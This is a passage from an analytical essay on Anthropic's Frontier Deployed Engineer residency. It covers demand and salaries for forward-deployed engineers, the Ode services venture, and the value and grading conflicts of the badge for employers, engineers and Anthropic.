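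That promise is demanding. Five engineers working full-time for 45 days have about 1,300 hours, more than the 750 that the invoice agent needs. But the agent also needs a month in shadow mode, which adding engineers can't shorten. The engineers would have to understand the clerks' work, build the agent and get it through the security review in about two weeks, or leave before it went live.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the size of its own forward-deployed engineering team. Garvan Doyle heads the team in the Americas, which suggests that it has branches in other regions. It was advertising jobs in Munich and Paris in September, according to Valletta Software's *Forward Deployed Engineer Jobs* (2026), so the hiring pause that Exponent recorded in July was probably short.

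### Demand for forward-deployed engineers

The labour-market company Lightcast found that the American and other employers it tracks posted more than eleven times as many forward-deployed jobs in January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, while technology postings as a whole grew by 13%. Fore, who reported these figures for Fortune, also wrote that forward-deployed postings had risen by more than 4,600% since 2023.

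Increases this large usually start from a small number, and the job is still fairly uncommon. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) reports more than 7,300 American postings in the first nine months of 2026. Nazarova's company, Evil Martians, hires out engineers, so it benefits when the role looks scarce, but the figure is a useful check. If about 6,000 of those postings appeared by the end of August, and if Lightcast counted roughly the same ones, there were perhaps 550 in the same months of 2025 and fewer than 150 in 2023.

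Counts also depend on which titles the counter includes. Fore found around four dozen forward-deployed openings at Palantir in early September, while Valletta Software, which sells software development, found 77 out of 310 a few days later. Palantir now advertises separate versions of the role for infrastructure, security, reliability and other specialities, and a narrow search would miss some of them. LeadDev reports that demand grew 729%, well below Lightcast's figure. Both figures show rapid growth, but part of it may come from firms giving the title to existing jobs, such as solutions architect.

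Salaries are some further evidence that employers want these engineers. The median advertised salary was more than $188,000, compared with about $145,000 for traditional software engineers, and some roles at Anthropic reached $400,000. Employers may be paying for experience and travel as much as for a scarce skill, so the roughly 30% difference doesn't measure the shortage.

Anthropic aims to train 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers, more than the number of postings Nazarova counted, but most of these engineers won't fill those vacancies. Marta, for example, will return to her own employer. If the programme works, it will relieve the shortage by reducing the need for such postings.

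### How a Frontier Deployed Engineer differs

Two kinds of Frontier Deployed Engineer can be compared with the older forward-deployed engineer role, because the residency admits engineers from consultancies and from companies that use Claude.

| | Forward-deployed engineer at the product's maker | Badge holder at a consultancy | Badge holder at the company using Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The maker | A firm that the client hires | The company itself |
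| Commercial interest | Wider use of the product | A satisfied client and further work | The company's own results |
| Access to the product team | Part of the job | Through the firm's partnership | Mentors for twelve weeks; nothing announced after that |
| Knowledge of the business at the start | Little | Often the industry, but not the company | Often years of experience |
| Length of stay | Weeks or months | The length of the contract | Until the engineer changes jobs |

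#### Whether an employee can be "deployed"

The word "deployed" fits poorly when a badge holder at Morgan Stanley builds an agent for Morgan Stanley, because the engineer already works there. It fits much better when a consultant from Accenture builds one for a client. Anthropic hasn't said what share of its 10,000 engineers will be in-house staff and what share will be consultants.

But an employee can still be an outsider to the people whose work is changing. Forrester reports that Uber sent 30 of its engineers who were best at using AI to sit with its finance, legal and human resources departments for two weeks at a time. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, explained that engineers can't learn enough about a process from diagrams and documentation to automate it. Over two months, 16 small teams worked this way. Afterward, one financial report took ten minutes instead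 of two days, and dividing capital among 150 cities took 30 minutes instead of 15 hours.

A company chose these success stories, and they show the speed of the new processes but not their accuracy. Still, they suggest that much of the benefit of sending engineers into the field comes from watching people work, which a company's own engineers can also do. Marta knows payment systems, but she had never spent a day with the invoice clerks. She will learn about the warehouse with the late delivery records just as a visitor from Palantir would, by sitting next to someone who has to phone it.

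She does have some advantages over a visiting engineer. She knows the company, and she will still be there when the agent's error rate rises six months later, whereas an AWS engineer would have moved on to other clients by then.

A visitor has advantages too. The company has signed a contract for the visitor's time, so nobody will ask them to spend two weeks fixing an old payment system, as Marta's manager might ask her to. A visitor can also tell the finance director that a procedure makes no sense, because they will leave when the project ends. That's harder for Marta, who may need the finance director's support for her next project.

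#### Loyalty and the way back to the product

The vendor's interest is clearest in sales. According to Orosz, many start-ups use forward-deployed engineers to help win customers who are unsure about the product. Such an engineer will find it awkward to say that a better supplier form would solve most of the problem. Marta's employer would welcome that advice from her, at least before it has paid for the agent. However, her training is in Claude, so she may still use Claude more often than she should.

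The vendor's interest can also help the customer. When AWS charges a fixed price based on results, it takes on some of the risk that the project will fail. If Marta's agent never goes live, her employer bears the whole cost.

An in-house engineer mainly loses contact with the people who make the product. Suppose Marta finds that Claude often confuses credit notes with invoices. An Anthropic engineer who had seen the same fault at three customers could report it to the people who train the model. Marta can tell her mentor during the twelve weeks, but she has seen only one company, so she can't tell whether the fault is common or due to her suppliers' unusual paperwork.

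Anthropic could, and probably should, collect such findings from thousands of badge holders, because together they would see far more businesses than its own staff can. Its partnership with the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services, announced in June, is a small precedent. The firm will contribute reusable skills and plugins to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, starting with insurance claims and lending advice. Forrester compares this to how findings flowed back at Palantir. The comparison is only partly fair, because a plugin gives other users a finished solution, while Palantir's engineers could also change the underlying product.

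By Orosz's definition, most Frontier Deployed Engineers won't be forward-deployed engineers, because they won't alternate between customers and the product team. Those at consultancies will be more like technical consultants, and those at Claude's customers more like senior in-house engineers with a special assignment.

#### Seniority

The two roles also differ in seniority. Anthropic wants only senior engineers for the residency, while Palantir has hired forward-deployed engineers with as little as a year of work experience after university. Management Consulted's *BCG Is Hiring Forward Deployed AI Engineers From Campus* describes the consultancy BCG recruiting students for the role. Salesforce, a major partner of Anthropic, announced plans in May to hire a thousand people at the start of their careers as "AI builders".

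Anthropic's higher standard makes sense in that a resident may be the only person in the building who has done the course, whereas a junior engineer at Palantir could learn from colleagues on the same site.

### The cost of sending engineers

Investors have long preferred software to services because software costs almost nothing to copy, while each new services project needs another team. Sending engineers to every customer gives up part of that advantage. As Neely puts the objection, if every serious deployment needs engineers on site, AI looks "more like a services business with a software core" and may have similar profit margins.

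The supply of engineers is also a limit. If Ode's 160 engineers worked in teams of five and moved on every 45 days, as AWS plans to, they could serve about 260 clients a year. This estimate is generous because it leaves no time for holidays, travel or projects that overrun. According to LeadDev, the job also requires rare skills and heavy travel, with a real risk of burnout. In November the AI companies and their private equity partners were still working out how to charge clients and hire enough engineers, according to The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*.

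The forward-deployed engineer model poses a different problem for consultancies, which make good money from repeat clients. An engineer who spends six months building a system leaves behind something the client's own staff can maintain. Management Consulted points out that the long stay brings the firm closer to the client while it lasts but "doesn't guarantee a reason to come back".

The usual defence of the forward-deployed model is that the work gets cheaper over time, because field engineers' findings improve the product and each new customer should then need less help. Palantir is the best evidence that a company can grow large this way. In its latest quarter before September, its revenue was $1.94 billion, up 93% from a year earlier. But that figure doesn't show how much of the growth came from the engineers or how much work each new customer now takes, since revenue can grow quickly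 even if every contract still needs an expensive engineer.

#### Training other companies' staff

Another solution is Anthropic's residency, in which customers and partners supply the engineers. At the median advertised salary of $188,000, $100 million would pay about 530 forward-deployed engineers for one year. Anthropic plans to spend the same amount training 10,000 people. If each of them led only one project a year, they would complete nearly 40 times as many projects as Ode could by the estimate above.

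Most of the cost remains, however. Employers pay ten thousand engineers at that salary a total of $1.88 billion a year. The invoice agent takes 750 hours whether Marta builds it or Anthropic does. Training lets Anthropic scale without employing everyone who installs its product, but the customer still needs enough work to justify a senior engineer's time. A company with one process worth automating might do better to hire a firm for three months.

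Palantir also uses partners. Accenture set up a business group for Palantir's software in 2025, and its *Palantir Forward Deployed Engineer*, a job advertisement for a post in Arkansas, uses Palantir's name and job title for an Accenture employee. PwC has a similar arrangement, according to Forrester. The idea that other firms can supply such engineers is therefore older than the Academy, though these examples don't show how well those engineers perform compared with Palantir's own.

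Forrester thinks that only the largest consultancies can staff thousands of engineers across thousands of organisations, and that nobody yet knows whether they can do it without reverting to ordinary project work. It expects companies to employ these engineers themselves eventually. It compares outside engineers to training wheels, and cites Pivotal Labs, a software consultancy that worked alongside its clients' product teams until they could carry on alone. If that forecast is right, badge holders who work in-house at the companies they serve are closer to what the role will become than Anthropic's own forward-deployed engineers are.

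Forrester's two-year timetable seems short for smaller companies. A regional hospital probably has no strong AI engineers to spare, while Uber had 30.

### Ode and Anthropic's partners

Smaller organisations like that hospital are the stated market for Ode with Anthropic, the services company Anthropic set up with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman* (2026) gives community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of organisations that could benefit from AI but can't build and run advanced systems themselves. At a group of medical practices, for instance, Ode's engineers might sit down with doctors who spend hours a day on paperwork and build tools that fit how the staff already work.

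Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced in July that Ode's core was Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, together with engineers from Anthropic. Fractional AI's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, run Ode. Parekh (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal in the newsletter post *AI*, reported that the three lead partners had committed around $300 million each and that Ode planned to sell far beyond companies owned by private equity firms. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy* that Ode bought a consultancy in August, its first acquisition since the launch.

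*Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg were planning a second venture, a consultancy in London and Berlin that would open by the end of 2026. It would mainly target business software companies and other white-collar industries. Anthropic and Hg declined to comment to the newspaper.

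#### Whether they compete

Accenture, Deloitte and the other partners also sell the services of engineers who put Claude into production. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture with Wall Street*, wrote that the May announcement put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. He noted that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software, which gives an AI company good reason to want some of that business.

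Anthropic responds that the market is large enough for all the firms and that they serve different parts of it. Its partners lead the work for the largest enterprises, while Ode works for mid-sized ones and is also joining the Claude Partner Network. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model".

Some evidence supports this. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, said in October that Ode could not keep up with its customers' demand, and he described the growth as nearly parabolic (凤凰网, *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场*, 2026). Gray has money in Ode and therefore has reason to sound enthusiastic. But with 160 engineers, Ode could hardly threaten Accenture, which alone pledged 50,000 certified professionals in July.

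The danger is greater for small partners. Anthropic has invited boutique consultancies into the residency, and these firms are more likely than Accenture to depend on mid-sized clients. Suppose a consultancy with 40 staff sends its best engineer to the residency and then bids for a project at a regional bank. Ode, whose name includes Anthropic's, can bid for the same project. Quartz (2026) reported when Anthropic announced the venture that it has Anthropic engineers on its team and works directly with Anthropic's research and product staff. The consultancy would have an engineer with the badge and any contacts that engineer kept from the twelve-week residency.

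Ode is "Claude-first" but will use rival models where Claude doesn't suit the job, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. This policy makes Ode more like an independent firm and may reassure clients who worry about biased advice. It is less welcome for small consultancies, which could have used the same flexibility as a selling point.

The firms also compete for people. Ode is hiring experienced engineers who can build AI systems in real businesses, and the badge is meant to identify such engineers. Anthropic hasn't announced any rule against Ode recruiting from its partners.

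AWS faces the same suspicion about its own engineers. In *AWS' Forward Deployed Engineers Is A 'Force Multiplier For Partners'* (Haranas, 2026), Sepehr Noorizadeh, president of the AWS partner BizCloud Experts, insisted that the new unit was a "force multiplier" and not a competitor. His firm relies on AWS for business, so it would be risky for him to say otherwise to the trade press. Taimur Rashid of AWS was more specific in August, telling Haranas that AWS brings engineering and scientific experience, while partners bring existing relationships, industry knowledge and the ability to operate at scale. That division works as long as partners lack the engineering experience, which Anthropic is training its own partners to have.

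The large consultancies seem to have prepared for competition by working with several AI companies at once. Capgemini and McKinsey sent engineers to Anthropic's first cohorts, and both have also invested in the OpenAI Deployment Company.

For now, Ode and the partners probably compete more for engineers than for clients, because there is more work than either can do. That would change if demand slowed, because Ode's investors would still expect a return on $1.5 billion, and large companies would be an obvious source of it.

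## What the badge is worth to employers, engineers and Anthropic

Marta's employer can judge how good she is by watching her work, so it sends her to the residency for the training rather than the badge. The badge is mostly useful to people who have never worked with her, such as a consultancy's clients or the next company she applies to.

### Employers

The training only has to save a little time to pay for itself. Marta's four days on the course cost her employer $4,800, and travel might add $3,000. At $150 an hour, the company recovers that $7,800 if the course saves 52 of the invoice project's 750 hours. Launching the agent two weeks sooner would also cover the cost, since the agent saves about $19,000 a month. If Anthropic charges a fee, the course would have to save more.

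The company will struggle to tell whether the course saved those hours. It nominated Marta because she was one of its best engineers, so she might have done just as well without the course. A large employer could find out more by choosing at random which nominees go first and comparing their projects with those of the engineers still waiting. With ten people in each group, though, it would only notice a big difference.

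Consultancies have more use for the badge itself, because a client has to choose a firm before seeing its engineers at work. But Capgemini's Pajot said he doesn't hear clients asking about certification counts, and a count of badge holders probably won't impress them much more. A client will care whether a badge holder is going to lead its project. Corfield told Millward that he wants a client who sees the badge to think, "I trust that that person is here to transform my business," but nobody has yet measured whether the test is accurate enough to justify that trust.

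#### Commonwealth Bank's code changes

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is sending an initial group of 20 engineers to the residency, according to *CommBank tops Asia-Pacific AI ranking, fast-tracks engineer training* (Martin, 2026), an article in the trade publication Australian Broker. The bank has also reported up to three times more code changes with AI. The residency can't have caused this, since none of its participants had finished by early December. The figure is still a useful guide to what employers hope for and how they might misjudge the results.

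The words "up to" mean that the bank's average could be much lower. The bank may also have a financial interest in good news about Claude, because it announced an investment in Anthropic in March 2025 (CommBank, 2025).

The figure is believable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

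| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Three times as many commits or pull requests, whichever the bank counts, is only a little above the study's average. But releases in the study rose by 30%. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

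Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the human work that comes after the code, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model with a single stage, finished output Y depends on code X and human effort H, each set to 1 before AI:

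Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, while the equal weights are an assumption made here for illustration. If code triples and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. If code triples and the company also gets 50% more out of the human stage, output rises by 82%.

This is a fairly good argument for the residency, because security reviews, evaluations and winning over the clerks all belong to the human stage. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports similar advice from Demirer, who thinks companies should move resources to the bottlenecks at the end of the process, for example by retraining some of their workers. But nobody has shown that four days and one project can raise anyone's capacity at the human stage by 50%.

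The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which is most of what a bank writes. A bank's agent doesn't have to attract customers in an app store, so more of the extra code may end up in use. But a bank has stricter approvals than a developer who publishes an app from home.

The bank has released some figures that come closer to measuring finished work. iTnews' *CBA's leaders are keeping a close watch on AI metrics* quotes the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, as saying that in one year it delivered 35% more technology changes and cut critical incidents by 30%. The 35% is close to the study's 30% for releases, but the two don't measure quite the same thing, and the bank was also renewing its infrastructure. The fall in incidents is more reassuring than any count of code, because a bank that tripled both its changes and its outages would be worse off. Marta's employer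 should likewise judge her by the share of invoices paid correctly.

#### Poaching

When a company trains an engineer, the next company to hire her may get the benefit. Demand for forward-deployed engineers is strong even where hiring is weak. Kanchwala cites figures from the data company Draup showing that openings for them at five large consultancies rose to 1,404 in the year to May, while the same firms' total postings fell by about 24%.

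The badge adds to this risk because any recruiter can see that Marta passed, whereas otherwise only her colleagues would know that she can take an agent into production. The median advertised salary for forward-deployed jobs is about $43,000 higher than for ordinary software jobs, so the company may have to pay more to keep her. A raise of half that gap would cost $21,500 a year, nearly three times what the company spent on the course and the travel.

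Where the law allows it, some employers ask staff to repay the cost of training if they leave within a year or two. But a rival willing to pay Marta $43,000 more could also cover her $7,800. The company's main advantage is that she is worth more there than anywhere else, because she knows which warehouse to phone and who can approve a change, so it can afford to match many of the offers she gets. It should also make sure that a second person can run the invoice agent, whether or not anyone is trying to hire her.

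An employer that refuses to nominate anyone also takes a risk, because an ambitious engineer who asks for a place may leave for a company that offers one.

#### Dependence on one supplier

Every resident leads a Claude project, so an employer that sends 20 engineers should expect about 20 new systems that run on Claude and 20 engineers inclined to use it for their next project. Corfield told Millward about people "using Claude almost as a platform", meaning as the base on which they build their other software. Anthropic would welcome this, but an employer's purchasing department may be less keen.

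A company could afford to switch one agent to a rival's model. Suppose moving the invoice agent takes 100 hours and costs $15,000. Moving 50 such agents would cost $750,000 and take 5,000 hours, almost three years' work for one engineer. If Anthropic raised its prices so that each agent cost $500 more a month, the company would need two and a half years to recover the cost of switching, so it would probably pay the higher price.

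Anthropic said in March that Claude was the only frontier model available through all three major cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic*. This lets a customer change the company that hosts Claude, but changing hosts doesn't help if the problem is Anthropic's prices or a new version of Claude that does the job worse.

Large employers can protect themselves by keeping several suppliers. CommBank said in *Proximity and pace* (2026) that it was working closely with OpenAI, AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft at its technology hubs in Seattle and San Francisco. A company with three AI engineers can't spread them across that many suppliers, but it can ask each resident to run the finished evaluation on at least one rival model before launch and again every year. Once the evaluation exists, running it again costs little and gives the company a rival's price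 to cite when its contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic has little reason to put this in the course, so employers will have to ask for it.

### Engineers

#### Research on hiring and pay

Marta's badge would join a crowded market that already includes other vendors' badges. OneTen and Burning Glass Institute's *Credential Fluency* (2026) describes so many credentials, from weekend bootcamps to programmes lasting months, that employers and workers struggle to separate "valuable signals from expensive noise". Some employers have responded by working out which credentials matter for which jobs. The report lists HubSpot and Infosys among those that build hiring around such credentials.

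On average, credentials come with slightly higher pay, and the difference is larger when they are relevant to the job. *The market value of non degree credentials*, published by the Brookings Institution in December 2025, used 37.7 million American résumés. A worker's first relevant credential came with 3.8% higher pay, compared with 1.8% for an irrelevant one. Each further relevant credential added 1.0%, while collecting irrelevant ones brought either nothing or lower pay. On a salary of $145,000, 3.8% is about $5,500 a year. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of person who gets credentials, because résumés can't show what the same worker would have earned without one.

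An experiment in *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market* (Athey and Palikot, 2024) deals with that problem better. It involved more than 800,000 people who had recently finished technology or business courses on Coursera. The experiment encouraged a randomly chosen group to share their certificates on business networking sites and made sharing easier. Sharing rose by 17 percentage points, and people in this group were 6% more likely to report a new job within a year. Both groups had taken the courses, so the difference came from making the credential visible, not from what the courses taught. But most of these learners lived in developing countries and had no degree. An employer would know far less about them than about Marta, who has worked on payment systems for eleven years.

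*Do microcredentials help new workers enter the market?* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2022), a study of an online freelancing platform, supports the same conclusion. It found that freelancers earned more after getting a microcredential, a small certificate for one skill, because clients were less uncertain about them and not because the freelancers had become more productive.

The closest evidence on the badge's value is a hiring experiment, *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026). All four kinds of AI skill tested raised an applicant's chance of an interview invitation above the 50% expected if recruiters were indifferent to AI skills. A formal certificate strengthened the effect only in some contexts. Recruiters' attitudes also mattered. Skills and certificates both helped less in graphic design, where 43.8% of recruiters viewed AI skills negatively and 49.0% positively. Marta would probably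 benefit more from being able to describe the invoice agent well than from having the badge on her CV.

None of these studies covers a credential like this one, for senior engineers nominated by their employers. There is also little research on whether a badge adds to other qualifications, such as a degree or work experience, or replaces them. Ehlert and Schimke started from this gap in *The Hiring Value of Digital Micro-Credentials*, a study of German employers. If the badge mainly reduces uncertainty, Marta should benefit most when she applies to an employer that can't easily judge her record, such as a company in another country or industry.

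#### Signalling

Economists call a credential a signal when employers can use it to infer something about a person that they can't observe directly. It can be a signal even if the holder learned nothing while earning it. But it is useful to employers only if it is harder for less able people to earn, since otherwise everyone would get it and they couldn't use it to tell candidates apart.

Suppose a badge raises an engineer's pay by $5,500 in the first year, and preparing for it takes evenings and weekends worth $2,000. Trying is worthwhile if the raise multiplied by the chance of passing is more than $2,000. It is for a strong engineer with a 90% chance, who can expect $4,950, but not for a weaker one with a 20% chance, who can expect only $1,100. Employers could then learn something about engineers' ability just from seeing who applied.

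In the residency, however, the employer bears most of the cost. Marta takes the course and builds the agent during working hours, so a colleague with a 20% chance of passing would have almost nothing to lose by trying. Weaker engineers therefore have little reason to rule themselves out, and any information the badge gives about skill has to come from rejections by the manager who chooses the nominees, Anthropic's interviewers and the graders.

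The early architect exam, by contrast, cost $99, and Anthropic said some candidates might have a promotional code from their firm. At that price, anyone who expected a $5,500 raise from passing should have tried even with a 2% chance of success. A price that low filters out almost nobody, though a cheap exam can still be informative if it is accurate.

A recruiter may learn more from Marta's nomination than from her final result, because her company chose her over her colleagues and Anthropic accepted her after an interview. Any resident would have gone through the same selection, including one who later failed.

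As more engineers earn the badge, not having it may also start to count against people. If most strong Claude engineers held it, recruiters would wonder about those who didn't, including freelancers and others who could not have entered the residency.

### Anthropic

#### Cost and pace

If Anthropic meets its target exactly, the fund provides $10,000 per engineer. *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* (Cabili, 2026) reported that each Claude Corps fellow gets a $10,000 grant on top of the salary. That leaves $55,000 per fellow for training, support and running costs, more than five times the amount per engineer. Fellows are beginners and stay for a year, so they should need more help, but the residency still has to be lean unless employers also pay a fee.

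Anthropic could earn this back fairly easily. By early 2026, more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year with it, according to CRN. Sending 20 engineers from one such customer would cost Anthropic $200,000, which it would take in if that customer's spending rose by 20% for one year. A smaller customer could be worthwhile too. If $1,500 of the invoice agent's monthly running cost goes to Anthropic, the agent brings in $18,000 a year, and 10,000 like it would bring in $180 million. These figures are revenue, not profit, and some of the agents would have existed anyway, but the programme could still pay for itself even if many of the projects failed.

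Anthropic also gains, in a way that is harder to measure, if job advertisements start asking for Frontier Deployed Engineers. Companies will then find it easier to hire engineers for Claude than for a rival's model, and some will choose Claude for that reason. Corfield told Millward that he wants the Academy to be "the gold standard for AI skilling" and internationally recognized.

The pace looks more difficult than the cost. The target requires about 830 new engineers a month until early October 2027. Commonwealth Bank's 20 engineers are a good-sized group for one employer, and Anthropic would need more than 40 such groups every month. If each of the eight organisations it named sent 20 people over October and November, that would make 160 engineers, and Anthropic would then need about 980 a month for the next ten months. Other organisations are taking part too, but the early numbers would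 have to be much larger to reduce that monthly figure significantly.

Anthropic hasn't defined "trained", and the target is easier to reach if engineers can count as trained without earning the badge. If everyone who completes the four-day course counts, the last engineers could start in December 2027, and the required pace falls to about 670 engineers a month. If only badge holders count, Anthropic needs more than 10,000 entrants. With a pass rate of 60%, for example, 10,000 engineers who finish the programme would earn 6,000 badges, at a cost of about $16,700 each.

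#### The conflict of interest

Anthropic sets the standard for the Frontier Deployed Engineer badge, teaches it and decides who meets it, and it also sells the product that badge holders will use. Many software companies certify people on their own products, but most of those certificates cover only knowledge of the product. The badge is also supposed to show good judgement about what a business needs, which is sometimes less of what Anthropic sells.

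The conflict could make Anthropic hesitant to fail people whose employers are valuable customers. If 12 of the 20 engineers from Commonwealth Bank failed, Anthropic would have to explain the result to a client that considers those 20 among its strongest engineers. The conflict could also lead Anthropic to set a standard that favors Claude. A resident might show that a rival's cheaper model reads invoices just as well. An impartial grader would give credit for that, but Anthropic hasn't said whether its graders would.

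A good reply is that Anthropic knows better than anyone how Claude fails and how to build with it, so an outside body would need its help to write a sensible test. Failed deployments also hurt Anthropic. If badge holders keep building agents that pay the wrong suppliers, their employers will stop using Claude and other companies will stop trusting the badge. Corfield described making sure that the technology "lands properly" as a duty of care, and Anthropic also has a financial reason to do it.

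The reply is more convincing about teaching than about grading. A lenient grader pleases a customer immediately, while the damage from a weak badge holder may take a year to appear and will be hard to trace to the test. The reply also covers only deployments that fail. Suppose Marta builds an agent that works well but costs $2,000 a month to run, when a better supplier form would have solved the problem for free. Her employer loses money, but Anthropic gains a customer, and the deployment hasn't failed.

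Anthropic's target gives it much less reason to be lenient than a promise of 10,000 badges would, because the target is a number of engineers to train. Anthropic could fail half of them and still say it had kept its promise.

Anthropic could keep the teaching and give up part of the grading. For instance, an outside examiner could regrade a random 200 of the first 2,000 final assessments without knowing the original results. At three hours each, that would take 600 hours, or $90,000 at the rate used for the invoice project, less than a thousandth of the fund. The regrading would show whether the graders had been lenient, and whether they had been more so with Anthropic's largest customers. It wouldn't show whether the standard favours Claude, so the examiner would also need to help decide what the test rewards.
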